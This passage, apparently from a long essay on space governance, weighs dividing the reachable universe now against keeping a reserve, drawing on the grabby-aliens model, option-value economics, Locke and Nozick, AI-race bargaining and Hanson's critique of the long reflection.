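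The model's numbers also depend on assuming that humanity's date is roughly typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations start, and that such civilisations visibly change the regions they hold. If they spread slowly, some of these regions should look enormous in our sky. We see none, so grabby civilisations probably spread at more than half the speed of light and arrive soon after their light does. On these assumptions, they already hold 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

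Hanson and colleagues do not calculate what a delay costs, but a rough figure follows from theirs. Suppose rivals surround us, and we would meet them at a distance *L* if we left now. If our probes travel at a fraction *f* of the speed of light and leave a year late, they are *f* light-years behind. The rivals and our probes close that gap from both sides, so the border ends up *f*/2 light-years nearer to us. Volume goes as the cube of distance, so the share lost is 3 × (*f*/2) ÷ *L*. And *L* is about *f* times the years until the meeting, so *f* cancels:

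share lost per year of delay ≈ 1.5 ÷ years until the meeting

The formula gives a loss of one part in 1.3 billion if the meeting is 2 billion years away, and one part in 130 million if it is 200 million years away. These losses are 4 to 40 times the loss from expansion. The estimates are probably somewhat too high, because they are calculated as if every rival were as close as the nearest one. In the unluckiest 1% of cases in the faster scenario, the nearest meeting comes within 6 million years, and the formula gives a loss of one part in 4 million.

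These shares amount to few galaxies, because each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies rather than billions. A civilisation with the smaller territory would lose one part in 130 million a year, or one galaxy every 1,300 years, while one with the larger would lose one part in 1.3 billion a year, or one galaxy every 43 years. The three or four galaxies that recede out of reach each year would matter little in a universe with grabby civilisations, since rivals would have taken most of them anyway.

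Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the geometry for two civilisations when one starts late. The late one owns the region inside a curved border, with a volume of

V = π(C − A)[3r²(C + A) − (C − A)²(C + A) + 2r³] ÷ 3C

Here 2*C* is the distance between the two starting points, 2*A* is the radius that the rival has reached when the late civilisation sets out, and *r* is the farthest that the late civilisation could get if it were alone. Suppose that we see a rival 3 billion light-years away, just as it begins to expand, and launch at once. The light took time to arrive, so the rival is already well on its way. Each further year of delay adds *f* light-years to 2*A* and takes *f* light-years off *r*. Putting these changes into the formula, with Olson's limit of 16.7 billion light-years for light, gives:

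| Speed of both civilisations | Our share of what we could have reached alone | Further loss per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of light speed | 27% | 1 part in 1.6 billion |
| 75% | 16% | 1 part in 880 million |
| 90% | 6% | 1 part in 320 million |

Faster travel makes the head start matter more. Above roughly three quarters of the speed of light, faster travel for everyone would shrink the late civilisation's territory in absolute terms. Two visible rivals could also enclose it on all sides. The distance to the rival matters little: over a wide range of speeds, moving the rival from next door to 8 billion light-years away changes the final territory by less than a factor of two.

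All this depends on whether we have any rivals, and estimates of how likely that is depend on a dispute in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist, and therefore a crowded universe. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from the observers who exist, and doesn't favour theories for having more of them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both assumptions to the same starting estimates. Under the self-indication assumption, our descendants could almost certainly meet many grabby civilisations. Under the self-sampling assumption, there is about an 85% chance that they could meet none, contrary to Hanson and colleagues, but this result reverses if we are certain that planets around long-lived stars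 can support advanced life.

The same study describes two sample universes. In the first, which fits the evidence best, civilisations expand at 80% of the speed of light and ours ends up with about 0.1% of the reachable volume. Our region would then have a radius of 1.65 billion light-years, a tenth of Ord's limit, and each year of delay would lose one part in 1.4 billion (1.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.65 billion). In the second, rivals are rare and we get 31%, so a year's delay loses about as much as it would without any rivals.

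Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, uses the self-indication assumption to estimate how much of the universe would stay empty forever, and gives a formula for the case where a full survey of the sky finds nobody:

share never taken = 1,268 ÷ (1,268 + 207,986*f*³)

At a tenth of the speed of light, 86% stays empty, compared with 4.7% at half the speed of light and less than 1% at 90%. If fast travel is possible, somebody else would almost certainly take a reserve that people left untouched forever. Olson himself considers the self-indication assumption the weakest part of the argument, because it produces such confident conclusions from so little evidence.

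An empty-looking sky gives only limited reassurance about rival civilisations. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) finds that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if they had already filled a substantial part of the universe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* also questions whether expansion would be visible, since machines could spread without capturing whole galaxies' worth of energy. If so, an empty-looking sky is weak evidence of how fast rivals spread, though they would still have to be rare enough not to have reached us.

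Nearby reserves are much safer from rival civilisations than distant ones. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, tried 81 combinations of assumptions about speed, the history of life and humanity's place in it. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away before they could expect to see one galaxy-spanning civilisation. The Virgo cluster is a fifth as far away. Rivals would use the galaxies they took, so those galaxies would not be wasted as uncollected starlight is. How bad it is to lose them depends on how much one values what the rivals would do there.

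### How the physical costs compare

| Physical effect | Share lost per year of delay | Lost in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight, if people can convert matter fully | 1 in 15 trillion | 0.000000007% |
| Starlight, if they can fuse all of a star's hydrogen | 1 in 70 billion | 0.0000014% |
| Starlight, if they can only collect it from a star like the Sun | 1 in 5 billion | 0.00002% |
| Expansion | 1 in 5.5 billion | 0.000018% |
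| Rivals, if the first meeting is 200 million to 2 billion years away | 1 in 1.3 billion to 1 in 130 million | 0.00008% to 0.0008% |

The loss to rivals could be the largest, and it is also the least certain. With only a 15% chance that rivals exist, the expected loss would be between one part in 9 billion and one part in 900 million a year, or about half to six times the loss from expansion. Even if the nearest rival were 6 million years away, a thousand-year delay would lose 0.025% of the territory.

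The losses also depend on the kind of reserve. People lose galaxies to expansion and to rivals when their probes have not set out, whoever owns the destination. They lose starlight when nobody uses the stars, even if probes are already there. A reserve that probes occupy but do not exploit would therefore avoid most of the losses to expansion and rivals, which are the larger ones, provided that its probes could keep newcomers out. With good enough technology, the unused starlight would amount to only one part in 15 trillion of the reserve's resources a year.

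## What can be gained by deciding later

A delay of a thousand years would put about one galaxy in 5.5 million beyond reach. Deciding later would therefore need to improve the outcome only slightly to justify the delay, as long as nobody took the reserve in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value such a delay for decisions about forests and valleys.

### The value of not building yet

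*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies wild land that people could develop but never restore. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

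Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the model in a simpler form. A planner can develop a tract of wild land over two periods. The planner develops a share, *d*₁, in the first period and can develop more in the second, but can't undo any development. The first period's benefits, B₁, are known, but the second period's, B₂, depend on an uncertain factor, θ, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses. Benefits rise linearly with development, so the best plan is always to develop all of the land or none of it.

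If the planner develops everything at once, later information makes no difference, and the expected value is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. If the planner holds back and never learns θ, the second-period choice has to rest on averages:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

A planner who holds back and learns θ in time can choose the better use in each case:

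V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The option value is V̂(0) − V*(0). It is never negative, because choosing the better use in each case can't do worse on average than choosing one use for every case.

Suppose a planner can build a resort in a forest now or leave the forest alone for ten years and then decide. Counting only the years after that, the resort would be worth $10 million more than the forest if the forest is ordinary, and $6 million less if a plant there yields a drug. The two cases are equally likely. If the planner still doesn't know which is true after ten years, the best choice is to build, for an average gain of $2 million (½ × 10 − ½ × 6). If the planner has found out by then, they build only if the forest is ordinary, which raises the average gain to $5 million (½ × 10). The option value is the difference, $3 million. Building at once is right only if the resort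 would earn more than $3 million during the first ten years.

If the resort could earn $50 million in those ten years, the option value would still be $3 million, but the planner should build at once. Fisher and Hanemann stress that a positive option value doesn't prove that waiting is best, because it measures what learning is worth to someone who has already held back. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, adds that the ability to build later has some value even to a planner who learns nothing, which accounts for the other $2 million in the example. Writers on investment often use "option value" differently, to mean the net gain from waiting after subtracting the value of acting now.

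Fisher and Hanemann also applied the method to a wild relative of maize that botanists found high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The plant grows back every year without replanting, and breeders hoped to pass this trait on to ordinary maize. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit and a 90% chance that developing the land would. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so developing the land immediately made sense only if it brought at least that much extra in the first period. Parts of the example are hypothetical, but it illustrates how an option can be worth keeping open even when its expected benefit is about a quarter of the alternative's.

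### When the argument applies

Option value exists only if the choice is hard to reverse, people will learn something relevant to it, and those who decide later can and will act on what they have learned. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis includes the first two conditions. The third is easy to miss because the model has a single planner who makes both decisions with the same aims.

A division of galaxies could be very hard to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people would make extremely durable institutions possible. Such an institution could store its goals in many places with digital error correction, and could consult a freshly reset copy of an AI system whenever it faced a high-stakes decision or was unsure how to handle a new situation. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend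 itself, it could pursue those goals for at least millions of years. The paper argues that this is feasible but says little about how likely it is. If such an institution did enforce someone's title to a galaxy, later people would have nothing left to decide about that galaxy.

The same techniques could make a reserve pointless. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a very cautious institution might block any reasoning that could change its values, and so halt progress in philosophy. If such an institution held the reserve, it would preserve the galaxies but prevent anyone from reaching a better decision about them.

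Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns just as much without developing the land, and call this assumption very important. It holds for the maize, since botanists can study a plant without building on its habitat. It holds only partly for space. People can do philosophy and build telescopes without allocating any of it, but they can't find out how self-replicating probes behave after a thousand rounds of copying without building some. Reserving everything would therefore prevent some of the learning that is the reason for waiting. A first allocation in the solar system could make that learning possible at a scale where mistakes are easier to contain.

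Henry's theorem also covers only all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in a straight line. It doesn't cover the choice of what *share* of space to divide first, and economists have found cases of this kind in which the prospect of learning makes it best to commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that these exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. They had farms and factories in mind, but their argument doesn't depend on the size of the investment.

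MacAskill's Forethought essay offers an encouraging example of later deciders using the choice left to them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s with agreements they called interim. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill recommends the same approach wherever people lack the wisdom to decide well, and includes the use of space resources among his examples. But a reserve might have to wait for centuries, whereas Intelsat's members waited nine years, and many of the same officials could have been present at both negotiations.

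### What there is to learn

*Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of people dividing territory before they knew what it was. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that split the lands across the Atlantic between them, although they had no maps and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. The people who already lived there had no say in the agreement, which is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese.

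People who divide space now would not fully know what it contains or how best to use it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like. He guesses that a future in which humanity survives will be less than a tenth as good as it could be. If that is even roughly right, there is a great deal to gain from a better decision.

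One open question is which minds count, and how much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, built a simple model of what would happen if a civilisation like ours spread through space along with its animals. The result was good overall when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, because happy people dominated the total, but bad when they weighted by the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominated instead. A human has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee, but counts for only about 293 times as much under the square-root rule. In this model, whether filling the Virgo cluster with life like Earth's would be wonderful or terrible therefore depends on a weighting rule for which nobody has good evidence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in the model's other assumptions, and changing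 those could reverse the result again.

The resources are also poorly understood. A star saved for later would be worth up to 270 million times as much as a star used today if Sandberg and colleagues were right about computing in a colder universe, but no more than a star used today if Bennett and colleagues are right. Physicists may well settle that dispute within decades, and also find out whether dark energy is fading. Anyone who sold galaxies today would have to set a price without knowing either answer.

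Moral questions may take much longer, and more time may not settle them at all. *Better Futures* argues that a very good future is a narrow target and that later generations are unlikely to home in on it by themselves. If so, the option value of waiting depends on whether people use the time to study these questions.

### Claimants who have not arrived

Delay may also be fairer, because most of those who could use the resources don't exist yet. They include people born later and digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains whose welfare matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists digital minds and space governance as separate challenges, but dividing up all of space would make them a single problem. If people handed out every galaxy and then concluded that digital minds deserve a share, they would have to take galaxies back from their owners to provide it.

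John Locke gave the classic argument for leaving some resources unclaimed. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that people come to own unowned land by working it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. He compared this to drinking from a river, which harms nobody because the whole river remains. A first allocation of only the solar system would easily meet this condition, since it takes one part in 10^20 of the starlight within reach, but an auction of every reachable galaxy would leave nothing for anyone born the following year.

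Leaving "enough, and as good" for later depends on the quality of the reserve as well as its size. A reserve of the outermost galaxies would contain most of the reachable universe but still be a poor one, because nobody could get there for tens of billions of years. A fair reserve would need to include galaxies at every distance.

The proviso is hard to satisfy when there is no limit to the number of later claimants. If each of the 8 billion people alive today took one galaxy, 12 billion would remain. With population growth of 1% a year, there would be about as many people as galaxies after 92 years (8 × 1.01^92 ≈ 20). Digital minds could multiply much faster. If one mind and all its copies each made a copy once a day, there would be more than 20 billion of them after 35 days (2^35 ≈ 34 billion), so a rule that gave every mind an equal claim would reward whoever copied fastest.

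In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick turned this problem into an argument against the strict proviso. Whoever takes the last free piece of land leaves nothing for the next claimant and so breaks the rule. The previous taker left only that piece, which nobody could take without breaking the rule, and so did not leave enough either. The same reasoning applies back to the first taker, so if land is finite and claimants keep coming, nobody may ever take anything.

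Nozick proposed a weaker rule, under which an owner must only avoid making others worse off than they would be if the thing had stayed unowned. People can follow this rule, but in space it permits almost everything. Someone born in 2200 couldn't have used a distant galaxy anyway, so its owner would only have to do that person no harm. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, the LessWrong post that proposes dividing only the nearest 1,000 light-years now, objects to this kind of outcome. It describes a permanent underclass of people who are rich by the standards of 2026, and so have enough, but whose share isn't as good as other people's.

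If the reserve were divided equally among an unlimited number of claimants, each would get nothing. Unequal shares are possible. If every generation released half of what remained, the reserve would never run out, though the tenth generation would receive only about a thousandth of the original (1 ÷ 2^10). That is still 20 million galaxies, but each generation would receive half as much as the one before, which is hard to call fair.

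Each generation could also pass on the authority to allocate galaxies instead of the galaxies themselves. In a letter to James Madison that MacAskill quotes, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years. The authority to allocate can pass through any number of generations, but it ends if one of them divides the whole reserve, so Jefferson's rule protects later people only if it also limits what each generation may do.

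Locke would have had doubts about a large reserve. He thought uncultivated land was largely wasted, and people who worked the land added to what everyone had. His argument supports leaving a share for latecomers, but it gives much less support to keeping that share idle until they come.

### The break-even rule

Waiting is worthwhile if the better decision makes up for what is lost in the meantime. By the same principle, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* says companies should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) counts the entry of rivals among the costs of delay, and this applies equally to space.

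For a reserve, let

- *δ* be the share that becomes unreachable each year, one part in 5.5 billion;
- *r* be the annual risk of loss;
- *T* be the number of years of waiting;
- *g* be the improvement in the decision, so that *g* = 0.1 means that people would use each galaxy 10% better.

Suppose for now that a lost reserve is worth nothing, and that galaxies divided today would be safe. After *T* years the expected value of the reserve, compared with dividing it today, is (1 + *g*)(1 − *δ* − *r*)^*T*. Waiting pays if this is greater than 1. When (*δ* + *r*) × *T* is small, the condition is approximately

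g > (δ + r) × T

With no political risk, the improvement only has to match the share of galaxies that expansion puts out of reach. An annual risk of 0.1% changes this completely:

| Waiting time | Improvement needed with no political risk | Chance of losing the reserve at 0.1% a year | Improvement needed at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000018% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 years | 0.000018% | 63% | 172% |

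The last column uses the full expression. The shortcut gives 10% for a century, which is close, but 100% for a millennium, which is much too low because (*δ* + *r*) × *T* is no longer small. The reserve's chance of surviving a millennium is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the decision has to become 1 ÷ 0.37 = 2.7 times as good.

A risk of 0.1% a year is only an illustration, and the history of reserves on Earth is a better guide to the true figure. At that rate, the political term is 5.5 million times the physical term (0.001 × 5.5 billion). If grabby aliens are taking one part in 130 million each year, the political term is still 130,000 times that loss. The political and physical terms would be equal only if a reserve could expect to last 5.5 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. A holder would therefore gain far more by cutting the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.09% than by launching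 its probes a thousand years earlier.

MacAskill's estimate suggests how much deliberation might gain. Suppose that dividing space today would lead to a future a tenth as good as the best achievable one. If deliberation raised that to an eighth, the future would be 25% better, which would justify waiting about 220 years at an annual risk of 0.1% (0.999^223 ≈ 1 ÷ 1.25). To justify waiting 1,000 years at the same risk, deliberation would have to raise it to about 27% (10% × 2.72).

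Learning probably slows down as people answer the easier questions, so at some point they should stop deliberating and decide. Suppose deliberation could at most double the value of the decision, and each century achieves half of the remaining improvement. With a political risk of 0.1% a year, waiting one century makes the expected outcome 36% better than dividing today, two centuries 43% better, and three only 39% better. Waiting more than about 690 years is worse than dividing today. With no political risk, the best time to decide would be about 2,400 years from now, when another year of thought would improve the decision by less than one part in 5.5 billion. Even if the reserve were perfectly safe, people should not wait millions of years to divide it unless they were still learning something important.

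The assumption that divided galaxies are safe favours dividing now, because it ignores the risk that owners lose their property to a stronger neighbour or a government that cancels their titles. The rule should count only the *extra* risk from leaving a region without owners. If raiders would seize owned galaxies at a rate of 0.06% a year and a reserve at 0.1%, the extra risk is 0.04% a year. Waiting a century would then require an improvement of about 4% instead of 10.5%.

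### If the people who decide later are worse

The break-even rule also assumes that whoever inherits a surviving reserve will use it better than people would today. Critics developed their case against this assumption in a related debate about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should secure its survival first, because survivors can still decide not to settle space, or even to stop existing, if that turns out to be best. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody would make such a choice in the worst futures, because futures whose inhabitants were able and willing to reflect carefully and coordinate would not be so terrible.

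Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point with invented numbers. They imagine an even chance that the future belongs to indifferent actors or to good ones. Independently, there is an even chance that the correct moral view gives most weight to preventing bad things (the "disvalue-focused" view) or that it values good things as well. Settling space then has these values:

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
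|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view is correct | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decline to settle |
| Balanced view is correct | −5 | 100 |

The option to decline raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. It removes a loss of 10 in the one case where good actors would otherwise make a mistake, but does not affect the loss of 100. In a fuller model, where the value of the future probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07. They also think slight progress would not be enough, because later people would need good enough values, knowledge and coordination to forgo settling space despite strong economic incentives. People who fell short on any of these would settle it anyway.

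Lukas Gloor, whom the forum post quotes, concludes that on the simple argument from option value, good behaviour is assured only where it is least needed. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because careful people may have some harm left to prevent and will know more about the world than we do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise accept that the option is worth more to someone who is mainly unsure about morality than to someone who doubts that future people will be altruistic at all. A commenter on the forum post complains that its title is easy to misread, since an argument against using option value to justify preventing extinction doesn't show that keeping options open is useless in general.

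If we don't survive, nobody decides anything, but if we don't set up a reserve, people alive now decide how to divide the space. To justify a reserve, later deciders therefore only have to divide the space better than we would, which is a lower bar than being wise enough to give it up.

The objection still matters, and the break-even rule can include it. Let *p* be the chance that good deciders inherit the reserve, and let *q* be what bad ones would make of it, compared with a value of 1 for dividing today. Leaving out the tiny physical loss, waiting pays if *p*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *p*)*q* > 1, or

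g > (1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ p

| What bad deciders would make of the reserve | Improvement needed if *p* is 90% | Improvement needed if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as dividing today (*q* = 0.5) | 6% | 50% |
| Worthless (*q* = 0) | 11% | 100% |
| As bad as dividing today is good (*q* = −1) | 22% | 200% |

A small chance that the reserve will pass to indifferent decision-makers is tolerable. Malevolent ones are much more dangerous, because the reserve would give them galaxies that might otherwise have had harmless owners. People who most fear astronomical suffering therefore have reason to want a short wait, or restrictions on what any later decision may allow.

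The table assumes that dividing space now would keep it out of bad hands, and much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true. If a tyrant who took over in 2300 could cancel every title, the galaxies would be lost whether or not people had divided them. Waiting would then make the bad cases no worse, so any improvement in the good cases would favour it. If the owners could defend their galaxies, or if an institution of the kind that Finnveden and colleagues describe enforced the titles, an early division would protect part of the universe from later tyrants, but it would also make the mistakes of the people who divided it just as hard to undo.

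One of the critics' own arguments favours holding space back. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in the forum post, warns that if people settle space before they have reflected together, their civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate against terrible outcomes. A reserve would keep people close enough to reflect together, but only if it delayed settlement and not just ownership.

Another commenter on the post argues that keeping options open works best for people who will make the later choice themselves, and that even they may lose their ideals before then. Humanity as a whole might accept vast suffering in exchange for vast happiness, or punish people who hold the wrong beliefs. A generation that reserves the Virgo cluster leaves it to strangers, and the length of the wait will affect who those strangers are.

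## How delay changes the bargaining and the people who decide

A single planner can't expect to do worse by waiting to learn more, but rivals might, because they may learn which of them is strongest. The main argument for dividing everything early is that everyone has a reason to accept fair shares as insurance as long as nobody knows who will win.

### A bargain before the race is over

Suppose two powers are racing to build superintelligence. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner could take every reachable galaxy. They could instead sign a binding agreement today to take half each.

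A power that values twice as many galaxies twice as much would gain nothing by signing an agreement that guarantees it half, because an even chance of everything is worth the same to it. But if returns diminish so that value rises with the square root of the share, four times as many galaxies are worth only twice as much. The agreement is then worth 0.71 to each side (√0.5), and the gamble only 0.5 (½ × √1 + ½ × √0). A guaranteed quarter would also be worth 0.5, so each power should sign for any share over 25%.

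Once the race is over, the winner has everything and would have to give something up in any agreement. The loser would gladly accept a single galaxy but has nothing to offer in return. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, in which learning an outcome before people have insured against it can make insurance impossible.

In practice, a lead may emerge bit by bit. Under the square-root rule, a power with a chance *p* of winning accepts any guaranteed share above *p*², and its rival accepts anything above (1 − *p*)². The room for a deal is what remains, 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*):

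| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The stronger side will reject an even split once its chance of winning passes 71% (√0.5). Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each side puts its own chance at 80%, each demands 64% of the universe, for a total of 128%.

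The *AI 2040* scenario depends on a similar bargain, over AI chips instead of galaxies. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that China, which is behind, would benefit from an enforced tie, while the American government signs because it can't control events as long as the race continues. MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. A country that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, so the argument holds only if returns diminish or the race itself is dangerous. If racing had a 20% chance of ruining both sides, two evenly matched powers would each have a 40% chance of winning, and even a country without diminishing returns would prefer a guaranteed half.

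The need for insurance therefore depends on what people want. Someone who wants a comfortable life gets almost all of it from a tiny share, but the LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that years of life scale almost in proportion to resources. People who want as many galaxies as possible have the least reason to insure, but they can still trade with people who want little. If one side cares only about preserving the Milky Way and the other about the total number of galaxies, each can be certain of getting nearly everything it wants, whereas a race would give each an even chance.

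All of these bargains fail if the winner can break its word. In *AI 2040*, each country audits the other's data centres so that neither can win the race in secret. Audits protect the bargain until one side wins, but then something else has to constrain the winner, such as armed forces run by AIs that both sides have verified would refuse to break the agreement.

### What the early bargainers would not know

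Besides not knowing who will win, the bargainers wouldn't know what distant galaxies are good for or which minds deserve a share. They might learn who is winning within a few years, but the other questions could take centuries to answer. They could therefore have good reason to settle shares early and leave everything else until later.

A division of space could be as hurried as the line that Spain and Portugal drew across the Atlantic after a single voyage. It might come out of an emergency convention on AI, or a secret deal between the US government and a few companies. The negotiators would be busy with crises and rivals, so they would have little time to think about galaxies. There would also be few of them, and two powers can insure each other at everyone else's expense.

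Some of this haste is avoidable. The First Geneva Convention began with Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who came upon the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book with concrete proposals. A committee of five took them up and organised an international conference. If people publish draft rules for space now, negotiators in a hurry may copy them, though the drafts can't include facts that nobody has discovered yet.

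### Competition for position

If bargaining power decides how the universe is divided, everyone has a reason to gain power before the division. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's own supplement on space governance raises the concern that people who expect such a division would compete for position during the development of AI, when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks. The post adds that the scenario's epilogue creates the same incentive, because it lets people turn the wealth they hold when AI arrives into galaxies. Anyone who believes this has a reason to take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay the payoff.

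A textbook model of contests gives a sense of the waste. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first expects to gain

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

Suppose two identical rivals spend *x* and *y* competing for a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The first rival's expected gain, after subtracting its spending, is greatest when *V* × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² = 1. Since the rivals are alike, *x* = *y*, and each spends *V* ÷ 4. Together they spend half the prize's value. A binding division into equal shares leaves nothing to compete for, so the spending stops. In a race to build AI, rivals would also compete by skipping safety tests, which endangers everyone else as well.

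A reserve eases this competition only if a lead today has little effect on how people later divide the reserve. If today's position would determine a fifth of the later outcome, the rivals are competing for *V* ÷ 5 and spend *V* ÷ 20 each. Impatience also eases the competition, because someone who discounts the future at 3% a year values a galaxy received in a century at about 5% of a galaxy received now (1.03^−100 ≈ 0.05).

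But a lead in AI may grow over time. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they start equal, the American one is about nine times as large after ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3). A participant in the forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that groups with self-replicating industry would all start growing at once, since a delay of even one year would be decisive. In that case, reserving distant galaxies would do nothing to calm the race for the solar system, and whoever won it could decide what happened to the reserve. The rivals would also have to keep competing until the final release.

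So a reserve without any agreement on shares probably prolongs the competition. The reserve could ease competition if the parties also limited how fast they grew in the meantime, as they do in *AI 2040*, where AI-assisted growth happens only in special zones that all sides monitor. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* favors later rounds of allocation because people can correct mistakes between them. It concedes that those who did well early might use their resources to enhance themselves and win again, so later rounds would need some kind of handicap.

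### Does waiting need a world government?

Someone also has to make everybody wait. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby aliens model, criticises the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Writers have proposed that this reflection last anywhere from centuries to millions of years.

The forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces the core of the argument. People's many small local choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. This can happen without anyone deciding on the change. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks an authority with that much control could fairly be called a world government. It would have to suppress much of the variety and competition that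 produce new ways of living.

Hanson also doubts that the wait would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate about values would come to think of it as ideal, and if ending it required broad consensus, a small group could block the decision. For example, if 20 groups decided independently and each had a 90% chance of agreeing to end the wait, all of them would agree only about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

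Defenders in the discussion reply that the alternatives are worse, since uncontrolled competition could lead to extinction or a future with little of what people now value. They add that a static period would have a precedent, because societies barely changed for most of human history. One participant would permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Someone who appears to be Hanson replies that this line is hard to draw, because with enough effort and resources people could reverse almost anything short of extinction.

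Part of the dispute is about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by emulated human brains. The same participant would prefer even an unregulated version of that economy to a reflection that never ends. Someone who would hate that future has more reason to risk a long pause.

*Long reflection*, the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the idea, reports an objection from Hanson and Felix Stocker. They argue that humanity can't reduce existential risk to near zero without first making some of the large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to inform, such as those about space, global government and the enhancement of minds.

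Hanson's criticism is strong against a pause in social change as a whole, but much weaker against a reserve, which postpones one kind of decision and lets people argue, trade and experiment in the meantime. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), gives spreading to the stars as an example of a choice that might justify a long reflection. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. One commenter considers it impossible to hold back technologies with strong selfish benefits, such as a cure for ageing, but makes an exception for expensive ones that benefit nobody soon, a description that fits probes to other galaxies well.

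How much of the criticism still applies depends on the form of the reserve. A rule that nobody may own the Virgo cluster requires little policing today, because courts can refuse to recognise the titles. Banning probes from the cluster requires control over everyone who can launch one, since a single self-replicating probe is enough to break the ban. The authority enforcing it would need much narrower powers than a government that manages social change, but those powers would have to extend everywhere.

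An expiry date on the rule would stop a small group from prolonging the wait by refusing to agree. MacAskill suggests that major new laws should lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years, or after AI systems have done a set amount of computing, in case those systems do centuries of thinking in a few years. But if the reserve becomes free for anyone to take when the rule lapses, the group with the fastest probes will vote against renewal.

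### Drift in values

The people who eventually divide the reserve may not want the same things as the people who set it up. Some of the difference will come from learning, which is the purpose of waiting. The rest is value drift, a change in values for other reasons, such as fashion, propaganda, or some groups having more children than others.

If each generation passes on 95% of the founders' commitment to some principle, 81% remains after a century (four generations), but only 13% after a thousand years (0.95^40). Uneven growth can also change who is in charge, even if nobody changes their mind. A group that starts with 5% of the votes and grows 1% a year while the others stay the same size has a majority after about 300 years ((5 ÷ 95) × 1.01^296 ≈ 1). With digital minds, this shift could happen much faster.

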